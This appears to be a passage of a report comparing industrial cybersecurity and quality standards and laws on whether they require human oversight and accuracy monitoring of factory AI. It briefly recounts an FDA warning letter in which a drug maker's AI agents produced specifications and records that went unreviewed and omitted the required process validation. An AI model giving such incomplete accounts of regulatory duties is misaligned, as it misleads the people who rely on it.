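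A general standard can hardly set the thresholds, because they depend on the product and the process. Suppose a car maker accepts at most 100 cracked panels per million. If 5,000 per million are cracked when they leave the presses, the model may miss 2% of them, so it needs a recall of at least 98%. If a new steel doubles the number of cracks, the same model misses 200 per million, and recall must rise to 99% to stay within the limit. Alarm thresholds also depend on local conditions. Gu and colleagues found that retraining criteria suitable for one plant could be too sensitive or too lenient at another, because the plants differed in equipment age, suppliers and ambient conditions. They now calibrate the criteria for each plant.

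## Do industrial cybersecurity standards require human oversight or model monitoring?

Industrial cybersecurity standards require companies to control who can change a system and to watch for attacks on it. The main ones do not require anyone to supervise an AI model's decisions or check that the model is still accurate. Voluntary guidance that nine government agencies published in December 2025 comes closest, recommending both human oversight and model monitoring.

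The gap is easy to miss because security standards and AI rules both use the term "continuous monitoring". In a security standard, it means looking for intruders and altered files, so a supplier can truthfully claim to do it even if nobody has measured the model's errors since installation.

### How ISA/IEC 62443 works

ISA/IEC 62443 is the main family of voluntary standards for the security of industrial control systems. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a US professional body, develops it with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each part addresses a different company or task.

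| Part | Who uses it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Factory operators | Running a security programme |
| 2-4 | Integrators and maintenance contractors | Security of the services they provide |
| 3-2 | Whoever plans the installation | Assessing risks and dividing the plant into zones |
| 3-3 | Builders of complete control systems | Technical security requirements for the system |
| 4-1 | Product suppliers | Secure development |
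| 4-2 | Product suppliers | Technical security requirements for components |

A zone is a group of systems with similar security needs, and a conduit is a channel through which zones communicate. A plant with an optimiser might put its distributed control system in one zone, its interlocks in a second and the optimiser's computer in a third. The conduit to the optimiser would carry temperature and level readings out and only two valve settings back. An attacker who took over the optimiser could move those two valves but not switch off the interlocks. Staff could also close that conduit and run the column without the AI, which helps with oversight.

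The planners then choose a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by people with simple tools and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. Unlike a safety integrity level, a security level does not specify a failure rate, so a system could reach level 4 even if its AI model were often wrong.

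Part 3-3 groups its technical requirements under seven headings, none of which concerns the quality of a decision. The headings cover checking who or what is logging in, limiting what each user may do, keeping software and data intact, keeping information secret, separating networks, reacting to security breaches, and keeping the system running. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) applies the same headings to internet-connected equipment.

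### What the requirements catch and miss

| Subject | What the series requires | Effect on the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| User authority | Only authorised people and programs may act | A visitor can't widen the valve limits |
| Audit records | The system logs events such as logins and configuration changes | Engineers can see which account installed a new model |
| Integrity | The system detects unauthorised changes to software and data | An altered model file fails its check |
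| Continuous monitoring | The system watches its security mechanisms and reports breaches | Repeated failed logins raise an alert |
| Change management | Staff assess and approve changes before making them | The supplier can't replace the model without the plant's knowledge |

Suppose an attacker steals a maintenance engineer's password and tries to install a model that keeps the liquid level dangerously high. At level 3, logging in from an outside network requires more than a password. If the attacker gets in anyway, the new file should fail its integrity check, and the audit log will show which account installed it and when. The operator can then return the column to normal control. An optimiser without these protections would be unsafe, however accurate it was.

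Now suppose that nobody touches the model, but deposits build up in the column's heat exchanger over eight months. The same valve movement delivers less heat than before, so the model's settings are slightly wrong and the column wastes steam. The system still meets all the security requirements, because every login is valid, the model file is unaltered, each setting is within its permitted range, and nobody has made a change that needs approval. The integrity check correctly confirms that the model is the one the engineers installed, but it can't show that the column no longer behaves as it did when they trained the model.

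Standard vulnerability assessments were not designed to catch failures like this, as ANSI, the American standards institute, points out in a blog post. Change management has a similar limit. It is meant to prevent changes whose effect on the facility is unknown or harmful, according to InstMC's *Cyber Security in Industry*. But the procedure starts only when somebody proposes a change, and drift occurs without anyone proposing it. In the press shop, a buyer who switches steel suppliers may not think of it as a change to the inspection system. A factory could easily improve matters by adding a question to its purchasing and maintenance forms about whether the change affects data that a model uses.

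In practice, "continuous monitoring" can mean something narrow. CIP, an open-source project that maintains a Linux-based platform for industrial equipment, had its software assessed against Part 4-2. The software met the continuous monitoring requirement with a tool that checks whether files have changed and records any differences. CIP reports that assessors tested input validation by flooding the software with malformed network traffic. Both tests are reasonable for a computer platform, but neither would reveal that an optimiser's valve settings had become worse.

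Part 3-3 also requires a system to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. For the optimiser, that could mean returning to conventional control, which is also the right response to drift. But the requirement applies to attacks, so the plant has to decide whether to use the same fallback when the model becomes inaccurate.

### Two approvals for a setpoint

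The requirement in Part 3-3 closest to human oversight is dual approval. At security level 4, the control system must be able to require two people to approve an action that could seriously affect the process. The standard's example is a change to a setpoint in a critical process, which is what the optimiser makes. The standard advises against dual approval where staff need to act immediately, as in an emergency shutdown. At level 3, a supervisor must be able to override users' normal permissions for a limited time.

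These requirements still demand much less than the AI Act does. A control system must be able to request approval, but the operator decides which actions need it. The requirements are meant to stop a malicious or careless person, so they don't require either approver to understand how the AI reached its proposal. They would also be impractical for an optimiser that changed its settings every 15 minutes, because two people would have to give 192 approvals a day between them and would probably soon stop reading the proposals.

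One argument for a broader reading is the series' own definition of a control system. According to ISASecure, which certifies products to the standards, the definition includes both the technology and the personnel and policies that can affect the "safe, secure and reliable operation" of the process. On this reading, model drift is a reliability problem in a system that the standards cover. ISA (2025) encourages this reading by giving ISA/IEC 62443 a key role in making industrial AI transparent and reliable.

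The narrower reading is more convincing. Including people in the definition means that the operator must train them and control their access, because untrained staff make a system easier to attack. It doesn't require them to judge an AI's output. The draft of a new Part 1-1 defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". Damage to a model from its own continued learning might count as an accidental change, but a frozen model's loss of accuracy when the plant changes does not, because the model itself hasn't changed.

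The series therefore requires control over who may act and monitoring for security, but not oversight of the AI's decisions or monitoring of its performance. Better performance monitoring would nevertheless improve security. If an attacker shifts a level reading by three percentage points, input validation will accept the false value because it is still plausible. Comparing the reading with a second sensor would reveal the error, whether an attack or a worn sensor caused it.

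### Have ISA and IEC issued anything specific to AI?

Neither body has yet added a part on AI to the series. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists the parts of IEC 62443 that were recently published or in progress in May 2026, and none is devoted to AI. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series, but was expressing personal opinions. New editions of Parts 2-1, 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 are in progress and could still cover AI. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, would also change the clauses on audit logs and continuous monitoring.

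The closest recent document, IEC's December 2025 specification on the industrial internet of things, has no clause on AI. It is still useful for an optimiser that runs on a supplier's cloud server, because it covers zones that exist only in software, the security duties that a factory shares with a cloud provider, and the contract between them. IEC automatically withdraws this type of document after four years.

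The same committee has other work on AI under way. Belliardi lists a temporary group on AI in industrial automation, the joint group writing the functional safety series ISO/IEC TS 22440, and a planned series on industrial software agents, IEC 63718. But Belliardi also lists "humans in/on the loop" and support for logs and audits among the standards that are still missing. Belliardi considers cybersecurity standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI more urgent than functional safety standards, and further behind.

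Part of the difficulty is that security standards assume engineers can reproduce faults and repair them one component at a time. If a supplier finds a flaw in a login program, it can reproduce it and issue a patch. But if the person detector misses crouching people, there may be no single line of code to correct, and the supplier may have to retrain the whole model. Belliardi also notes that some incidents involving AI may be impossible to reproduce, which makes it hard to show that a correction has worked.

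### Protecting machinery against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety software against corruption and to ensure that connecting another device to a machine does not make the machine dangerous. EN 50742, a planned security standard for machinery that covers this subject, was in its final vote in October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption* by the consultancy IBF Solutions.

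CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), in the version that national bodies commented on until February 2026, defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could lead to a hazardous situation. This definition covers an attacker altering the person detector's model, but not new workwear making the detector less accurate, because the workwear doesn't change the machine's data.

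A manufacturer first assesses the machine's ordinary hazards, then considers how someone could use its connections to disable the protective measures. Under the draft, the manufacturer can't argue that nobody would want to attack its customers, because nobody can predict this. But it may consider how exposed the machine is and how much skill and time an attack would take. This assessment gives each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL).

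| Level | Typical situation | How the machine checks safety software for changes |
|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | Completely isolated safety system | No check required |
| SRSL1 | An attack could succeed only in very specific circumstances | At start-up |
| SRSL2 | An attack has a reasonable chance of succeeding | At start-up and periodically |
| SRSL3 | An attack is highly likely to succeed, for example through an internet connection | At start-up and periodically, using cryptography |

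A lower level may be enough if the possible injury is reversible. Security measures must not make the safety function worse, and the draft mentions the delay that cryptography can add. If encryption delayed the robot's stop command by 50 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would get 8 centimetres closer before the robot stopped, so the integrator would have to add those 8 centimetres to the safety distance.

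The draft also adds detail to the Machinery Regulation's five-year log of interventions. The machine must record what type of safety-related software or setting changed, and let people reconstruct the order of events. The log must identify each software version but need not contain a copy. A supplier that retrains its detector every three months will release 20 versions in five years. After an accident, investigators could learn from the log that version 14 was running, but could test that version only if the supplier had kept it. Suppliers should therefore archive every released model.

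Manufacturers that already use ISA/IEC 62443 can follow a second route, which takes selected requirements from Parts 3-3 and 4-2. CENELEC's selection for complete machines includes user authorisation, integrity checks and access to audit logs, but it leaves out the requirement on continuous monitoring, so nobody has to watch the logs. It also sets user authorisation at level 2, below the levels that require supervisor override and dual approval.

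The draft does not address the role of the user, and it exempts machinery installed before its publication. It therefore requires neither human oversight nor monitoring of a model's accuracy. The details could change in the published version, but it is unlikely to cover drift because the standard is about corruption.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 add

Two EU laws on cybersecurity also affect factory AI. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to companies that sell connected hardware and software, such as a robot controller or an inspection camera. The NIS2 Directive, (EU) 2022/2555, applies to organisations that run important services or factories. A robot maker may have to comply with both because it sells connected products and operates a plant.

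Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, record relevant activity such as access to data, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security, has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

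The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a wrong output does not always count as one. If a printed pattern on a jacket reliably made the person detector ignore whoever wore it, the manufacturer should probably treat that as a vulnerability, since an attacker could use it. If the detector had trouble detecting people in a dim corner of the factory, the act would probably not apply, although the danger to a worker could be just as great.

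A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI, but not its requirements for accuracy or robustness. The Cyber Resilience Act does not address human oversight. European standards to support it are well advanced. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, lists two parts of EN 40000, on vocabulary and on managing product risks, as being in a formal vote dated 9 October 2026.

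NIS2 generally covers medium-sized and large companies in the sectors it lists, including makers of machinery, vehicles, electronics, electrical equipment, medical devices, chemicals and food. A large car maker's press shop is covered, but a furniture factory usually isn't. NIS2 is a directive, so national laws set the exact duties. Several countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing these laws.

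Covered companies must manage cybersecurity risks through measures such as access control, staff training, secure maintenance and checks on suppliers, and must assess whether these measures work. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. They might also have to report an incident that wasn't an attack, such as a faulty update to the optimiser that brought down the plant's control system and halted production. A model that slowly wasted more steam would not normally count as an incident, because it would not compromise data or make a system unavailable.

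NIS2 requires a company's directors to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training themselves. A board could meet these duties in full even if nobody on the factory floor had authority to stop an AI. Neither law requires people to oversee a model's decisions or measure its errors.

### What the nine agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* directly addresses human oversight and model monitoring. CISA and eight other agencies wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice suits any factory with operational technology (OT). It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

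CISA and the other agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A model that only makes recommendations is easier to manage, since a plant can put them through its existing change procedure.

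The word "limit" still allows an AI to actively change control logic, but the agencies suggest creating points at which a person has to intervene. These can depend on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. A plant could apply all three to the optimiser. The model might make valve changes of up to 2% by itself but need approval for larger ones. If two level sensors gave different readings, the controller could hold the valves still until the operator decided what to do. The AI could also pause whenever the column started up or shut down, until somebody switched it back on.

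NSA (2025) summarises the advice as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions. That suits the optimiser, because approving every small adjustment would take a lot of time for little benefit. It does not work for the person detector, because the detector's most critical decision is also its fastest. For the detector, the guide's more relevant advice is its warning that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial environments, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

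Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. The agencies give no figures, so each plant has to choose its own. The optimiser's plant might return to conventional control if the average error in the liquid level over an hour is twice its baseline, or if the limiter rejects ten proposed settings in a day. Written thresholds would have helped the operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because those operators could have checked measurements against the thresholds instead of asking for permission.

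A fallback is useful only if staff can still run the plant on it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to operate equipment manually, and recommend training them to check the AI's output by other means, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also advise buyers to get control over when AI features are on or off. Suppliers should have to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. That clause would be worth having in any contract, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems and only after harm has occurred.

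### The predictive-maintenance example

The guide's most concrete advice on monitoring concerns a model that reads OT data and recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The model can't write to the control system. Even so, the agencies recommend the following checks:

- a control chart that detects unusual values among the predictions
- live displays of the model's performance, ideally on the screens operators already use
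- a record of the model's inputs and outputs, with times
- regular attempts by testers to attack or mislead the system
- limits on its network connections

These checks combine security and performance monitoring, which the standards treat separately or cover only partly. But a control chart on predictions can miss a model that is consistently wrong. Suppose the model normally predicts that pump bearings will last about 300 days, and the chart's limits are 240 and 360. The factory switches to a cheaper lubricant, which shortens the bearings' life to 200 days. The model has no data on lubricants, so it continues to predict about 300. Its predictions stay within the limits, so the chart triggers no alarm while the pumps start to fail. Staff would find the problem sooner by comparing predictions with the wear they see when they open a pump.

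Other parts of the guide partly fill this gap by advising operators to set performance indicators, review them regularly with suppliers, and understand how often the model raises false alarms compared with real ones. If a model checks each of a plant's 50 motors daily, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If two motors a year were about to fail, only about one alarm in ten would be genuine, even if the model caught both.

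The agencies also describe a fictional company that is considering AI maintenance for a generator. The system should warn of failures 30 days ahead, and the company will judge it by whether downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. These are good measures because they depend on what happens to the equipment and not only on what the model predicts, but they take a long time to assess because a generator that fails once every two years provides little evidence. The agencies give premature replacement as the risk of a wrong prediction. A missed failure would often be worse, and a plant that adapts the example should add that risk.

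The guide describes current international AI standards as "broadly aligned" to office IT, but a plant may need a different response to a fault. An IT team that suspects a server is faulty can usually disconnect it and investigate, with some inconvenience to users, but abruptly disconnecting the optimiser could leave two valves in the wrong position unless engineers have prepared a fallback. The agencies recommend that operators check whether each AI standard suits their plant, and list three documents on securing AI from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Those documents also concern security, so they would not provide the missing method for measuring drift.

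### NIST's guides

NIST has two relevant projects, and neither has yet produced final guidance on AI in factories. The current edition of its guide to OT security, SP 800-82, is Revision 3, from September 2023. It recommends security monitoring and adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to industrial equipment. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed adding or expanding guidance on AI and machine learning in Revision 4, and asked for suggestions by 23 February. The notice did not include a draft, so factories can't follow Revision 4 yet.

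The second project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used voluntary guide, to AI. NIST published the preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. The new name uses "SI" because an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

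The draft profile goes a little beyond ordinary security. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the profile recommends ensuring the relevant teams can assess an AI's decisions and respond when it makes errors. For the inspection model, this would mean having somebody who can tell a crack from an oil streak and knows what to do if the model confuses them. The recommendation covers part of human oversight and implies some monitoring, because a team can respond only to errors it discovers.

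NIST has also started to treat AI malfunctions as incidents, even when no attack is involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting where more than 400 participants discussed malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs, and NIST is considering a separate section on such cases in its incident response guide. It also plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change. A future version of the guide could therefore cover how a factory should respond to a drifting optimiser, which the current security guides do not.

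### Legal force and content compared

In this table, oversight means a person's ability to judge, override or stop an AI, and monitoring means checking that its outputs are still good enough.

| Document | Legal force | Human oversight | Model monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law makes it binding | Not required. Controls who may act, and at level 4 the system must support dual approval | Not required. Requires security monitoring |
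| Draft EN 50742 | Voluntary. Presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal cites it | Not required. Does not address the user's role | Not required. Requires integrity checks and logs of interventions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on sellers of connected products, mostly from December 2027 | Not required | Not required. Requires security records and vulnerability handling |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law on many medium-sized and large manufacturers | Not required for AI. Directors must oversee cybersecurity | Not required. Companies must assess whether security measures work |
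| Nine-agency guidance | Voluntary | Recommended, especially for critical decisions and active control | Recommended, with thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
| NIST SP 800-82, Revision 3 | Voluntary for private factories | No specific recommendation for AI | Recommends security monitoring only |
| NIST's AI cybersecurity profile | Voluntary, preliminary draft | Recommends that teams can assess AI decisions and respond to errors | Implied, because teams must find errors before they can respond |

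## Which rules cover factory AI that is not high-risk?

Most AI for inspection, maintenance and optimisation is not high-risk, because it neither protects people nor endangers them when it fails. For such AI, the AI Act requires little more of a factory than supporting its staff's AI literacy, and the other rules depend mainly on what the factory makes. A medicine manufacturer has to validate an inspection model before use and keep checking it. Carmakers set similar requirements for their suppliers by contract, but a furniture maker may install the same model without testing it.

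Laws on the equipment still apply. An inspection station needs guards and stop controls under machinery law, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will cover the security of new connected cameras. Neither law regulates the accuracy of the model's answers.

### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act covers companies that supply or use almost any AI system except, on a literal reading, high-risk AI in machinery. It originally required them to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people who operate AI for them. In the Omnibus, the European Union reduced this to measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and added that companies don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

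A factory can therefore comply even if some of its inspectors still don't understand the model. The factory must consider their training and how they use the AI, so a general online course about chatbots would suit them poorly. An hour reviewing cracks the model missed last month would be more useful, but the Act does not require anything so specific. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

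### The status of Annex 22

Medicine manufacturing has the most detailed rules for AI outside the high-risk category. EU law requires manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines consistently and to the right quality. Inspectors use the Commission's detailed GMP guide to judge whether a plant complies. The guide mostly says "should", but a plant that ignores it without an equally good alternative risks losing its GMP certificate or licence.

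Annex 22 will be the guide's first annex on AI. The Commission published a draft in July 2025 with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates from more than 50 countries. The consultation ended on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency, or EMA (2026), which then expected a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give a later publication date of early 2027 as the plan, and Annex 22 was still a draft in early November.

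The delay is partly due to a dispute about generative AI. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as large language models and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions sent to experts, including whether guardrails can reliably contain fabricated data and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and oversight to be enough. The final annex could therefore differ from the draft on this point.

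Until then, AI in plants that make human medicines falls under the general rules on computerised systems in Annex 11. According to the European Pharmaceutical Review, Annex 11 was last substantively updated in 2011 and was never written with machine learning in mind. It already requires manufacturers to validate these systems, control changes to them and periodically confirm that they remain valid. If the supplier of a vial-inspection camera replaces the AI model in an update, the plant must therefore treat the update as a controlled change.

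The rules on computerised systems have more legal force for makers of veterinary medicines than for makers of human medicines, who have guidance. Since 16 July 2026, veterinary manufacturers have been subject to an EU regulation that turned much of the old guidance from "should" into "shall", according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. The regulation includes an annex on computerised systems, which is directly binding on these manufacturers.

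### Which models the draft allows

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera that accepts or rejects vials is critical, but a model that predicts when a warehouse conveyor will need a new motor usually isn't.

For critical applications, the draft accepts only static models, whose parameters no longer change, and only those that always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use models that keep learning, or generative AI, in these applications. The draft excludes language models by name, even if their randomness is switched off to make their answers repeatable. In less critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output of generative AI is suitable.

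These limits make a model easier to test, but they don't make it accurate. A frozen model that misclassifies a hairline crack as a reflection will repeat the error whenever it is given the same image. The limits also allow retraining. A plant may replace its model every three months if it treats each version as a change and justifies its decision on whether to test again.

### Acceptance criteria and test data

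Before testing starts, an expert in the manufacturing process must define how well the model has to perform. The draft sets no universal figure, but the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A plant therefore needs to know how well its current inspectors perform, which it may never have measured.

Suppose inspectors find 85% of defective vials. The plant tests a model on 400 defective vials and gets these results:

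| Defect | Vials in the test | Found by the model | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Cracks | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Glass particles | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 400 | 363 | 91% |

The model performs better than the inspectors overall but much worse at finding glass, which could injure a patient. To guard against this, the draft requires manufacturers to divide the test data into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect, and allows different criteria for each.

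Each subgroup must also be large enough to support a reliable conclusion. With only 40 glass-particle vials, a model would have to find at least 38 to show with 95% confidence that its true detection rate is above 85%. If it found 34 (85%), the true rate could still be below 75%.

The draft's rules on independent test data are stricter than ordinary engineering practice. If the test images come from the same pool as the training data, developers must never have had access to them. The plant must also record who opens the test images and how often anyone uses them. If engineers try 20 versions of a model on the same images and keep the best, part of its score will be due to luck. Photographs of the same vial generally can't appear in both the training data and the test data. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model, although in a small team they may do so alongside a colleague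 who has not seen the data.

These rules are hard to meet for rare defects. The test data must include all common and rare variations, yet the draft advises against using generative AI to create it. A plant that sees a certain crack once a year would have to collect examples for decades or damage vials deliberately. Damaging vials is probably better, provided experts confirm that the cracks look like real ones.

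Manufacturers must also check which features led to each decision, for example with a heatmap. If every defective vial in the training set had a blue sticker, the model may have learned to reject vials with blue stickers. It would then do very well on test vials with the same stickers but fail on the production line.

A plant that buys a finished camera still has these duties. It must have the documentation and review it even if the supplier trained and tested the model, so it should agree on access to the test records before signing the contract.

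### Confidence thresholds and human review

During testing, the system should record the model's confidence in each answer where applicable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark the vial as "undecided" instead of classifying it. If a plant fills 100,000 vials a day and 0.5% are marked undecided, an inspector would have to check 500 vials, which would take about 83 minutes at ten seconds each. A higher confidence threshold would catch more errors but take more of the inspector's time.

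The draft does not require a person to review every output of a fully tested model. It lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision. In that case, the description of the model's intended use must include the operator's responsibility, and the plant must keep records of the reviews and monitor the operator's training and performance "like any other manual process". The operator may have to review every output, depending on the risk and on how much testing the model has had.

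This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to enable effective oversight but does not require a factory to measure each overseer's performance. Measurement matters because, in the circuit-board experiment described earlier, students who checked after a robot missed about a third of its errors. A plant that reduces its testing and relies on someone who misses that many errors could end up with a worse process than before.

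Even careful reviewers can miss a pattern when they check AI outputs one at a time. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used AI to rate the seriousness of production problems, and its quality team approved each rating. Each one looked plausible by itself, and reviewers noticed only after comparing several months of results that one packaging site never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a sterile-manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely appeared in the packaging site's reports. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

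### Monitoring after installation

The PIC/S draft requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and its inputs. Performance might fall if a lamp dims, for instance. The plant must define measures of input drift and check that new data still resemble the data it used to test the model. The draft doesn't specify methods, alarm limits or how often to check, so the plant would have to choose among the sampling and drift methods described earlier.

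Its rules on change control suit machine learning unusually well. The plant must evaluate any change to the model, the system around it or the process, including changes to the objects the model examines. If the plant orders vials from a new glassmaker, it must decide whether to test the camera again and justify a decision not to. The same rule would have prompted a check in the press shop before the new steel arrived.

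The draft is therefore more specific about testing and monitoring an inspection camera than the AI Act is about high-risk systems. The AI Act requires appropriate accuracy and a monitoring plan, but it doesn't require a model to match the process it replaces, and it doesn't bar people who have seen the test data from training the model.

### The US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no equivalent of Annex 22 and applies its existing, binding manufacturing rules. They require a quality unit that approves or rejects products, and a written programme of routine checks on automatic equipment. The equipment rule does not mention AI, but it covers an inspection camera. Manufacturers must also show that a process works before they sell its products, and then keep overseeing its performance. FDA's *Naturich Cosmetique Labs* (2025), a warning letter that did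 not concern AI, calls this "ongoing vigilant oversight".

In April 2026 FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI for the first time, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) states that the company, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. It had also sold products without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it did not know validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

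The agency did not object to the use of AI itself. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation that it uses for its manufacturing duties. Even with that review, the EU draft might not allow a language model to write specifications. A specification determines which batches pass, so writing one could count as a critical application, for which the draft excludes language models.

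The letter is weak evidence of how the agency would treat an inspection model. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the plant, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, so it would probably have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The earlier ones focused on whether AI products were medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

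US and EU expectations may still converge. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, reports that US and EU regulators issued ten joint principles on AI in January 2026 and that two FDA employees serve on the group drafting Annex 22.

### Medical devices and cars

ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to validate a production process if later checks can't or don't verify its output. Binding FDA rules have included the standard since February 2026. Suppose a machine seals sterile pouches and a camera examines every seal. If the camera reliably detects leaks, it verifies the output. If some leaks are invisible from outside, the manufacturer must validate the sealing process. Either way, the manufacturer must validate the camera's software before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort that matches the risk.

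Many carmakers contractually require their parts suppliers to meet the quality standard IATF 16949. Suppliers must use statistical studies to measure how much their inspection equipment's results vary. For the press shop's camera, this could mean running the same 50 panels past it three times and comparing the results with each other and with the known defects. Suppliers that rely on a device to catch mistakes must also have a plan for when it fails and test it with real or simulated failures, such as a panel known to be cracked.

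### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI, whatever the system's risk level, and factories can be certified to it. Several of its clauses and controls concern performance or oversight.

| Clause or control | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 9.1 | Decides what to monitor and measure, how and when, and evaluates the results |
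| 9.2 and 9.3 | Carries out internal audits and management reviews |
| A.3.2 | Assigns roles and responsibilities for AI |
| A.6.2.4 | Defines how to verify and validate AI systems |
| A.6.2.6 | Defines what ongoing operation requires, including performance monitoring |
| A.6.2.8 | Decides when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| A.9.2 to A.9.4 | Sets processes and objectives for responsible use, and keeps to the intended use |

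The numbered clauses are compulsory for any organisation that claims to meet the standard. The organisation compares the listed controls, marked "A", with its own risks and can leave one out if it gives reasons. Human oversight appears mainly in the guidance on control A.9.3, which suggests human reviewers with authority to override the AI. A factory could therefore meet the standard without anyone reviewing its inspection model's decisions, if it had assessed the risk and justified that choice.

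The standard sets no accuracy level because it covers how an organisation is managed, not a particular product. A sensible detection rate for cracked brake parts would be meaningless for software that forecasts orders. A factory could set a target of finding 70% of scratches, measure the result monthly and still meet the standard, even if its customers expected 95%. A buyer who needs a specific detection rate should write it into the contract.

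### The same camera in two plants

A supplier might sell the same inspection camera to a plant that fills vials with sterile medicine and to a plant that makes chairs. The AI is not high-risk in either plant, but the two plants have very different duties.

| | Medicine plant | Furniture plant |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Validate the camera and show that it is at least as good as manual inspection | No specific duty |
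| During production | Check it with defective samples before start-up and at intervals during each batch | No specific duty |
| When the supplier changes the model | Assess and approve the change | No specific duty |
| Human decision | A qualified person certifies each batch before release | The factory decides |
| Staff | GMP training and the AI literacy duty | The AI literacy duty |
| Added by Annex 22, if adopted as drafted | Independent test data, checks on the features used and monitoring of input drift | Nothing |

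The medicine plant's current duties come from the guide's Annex 11, its Annex 1 on sterile products, and the law on releasing batches. The qualified person's certification is a form of human oversight, but it applies to a whole batch. The qualified person doesn't look at each vial and relies on evidence that the camera worked.

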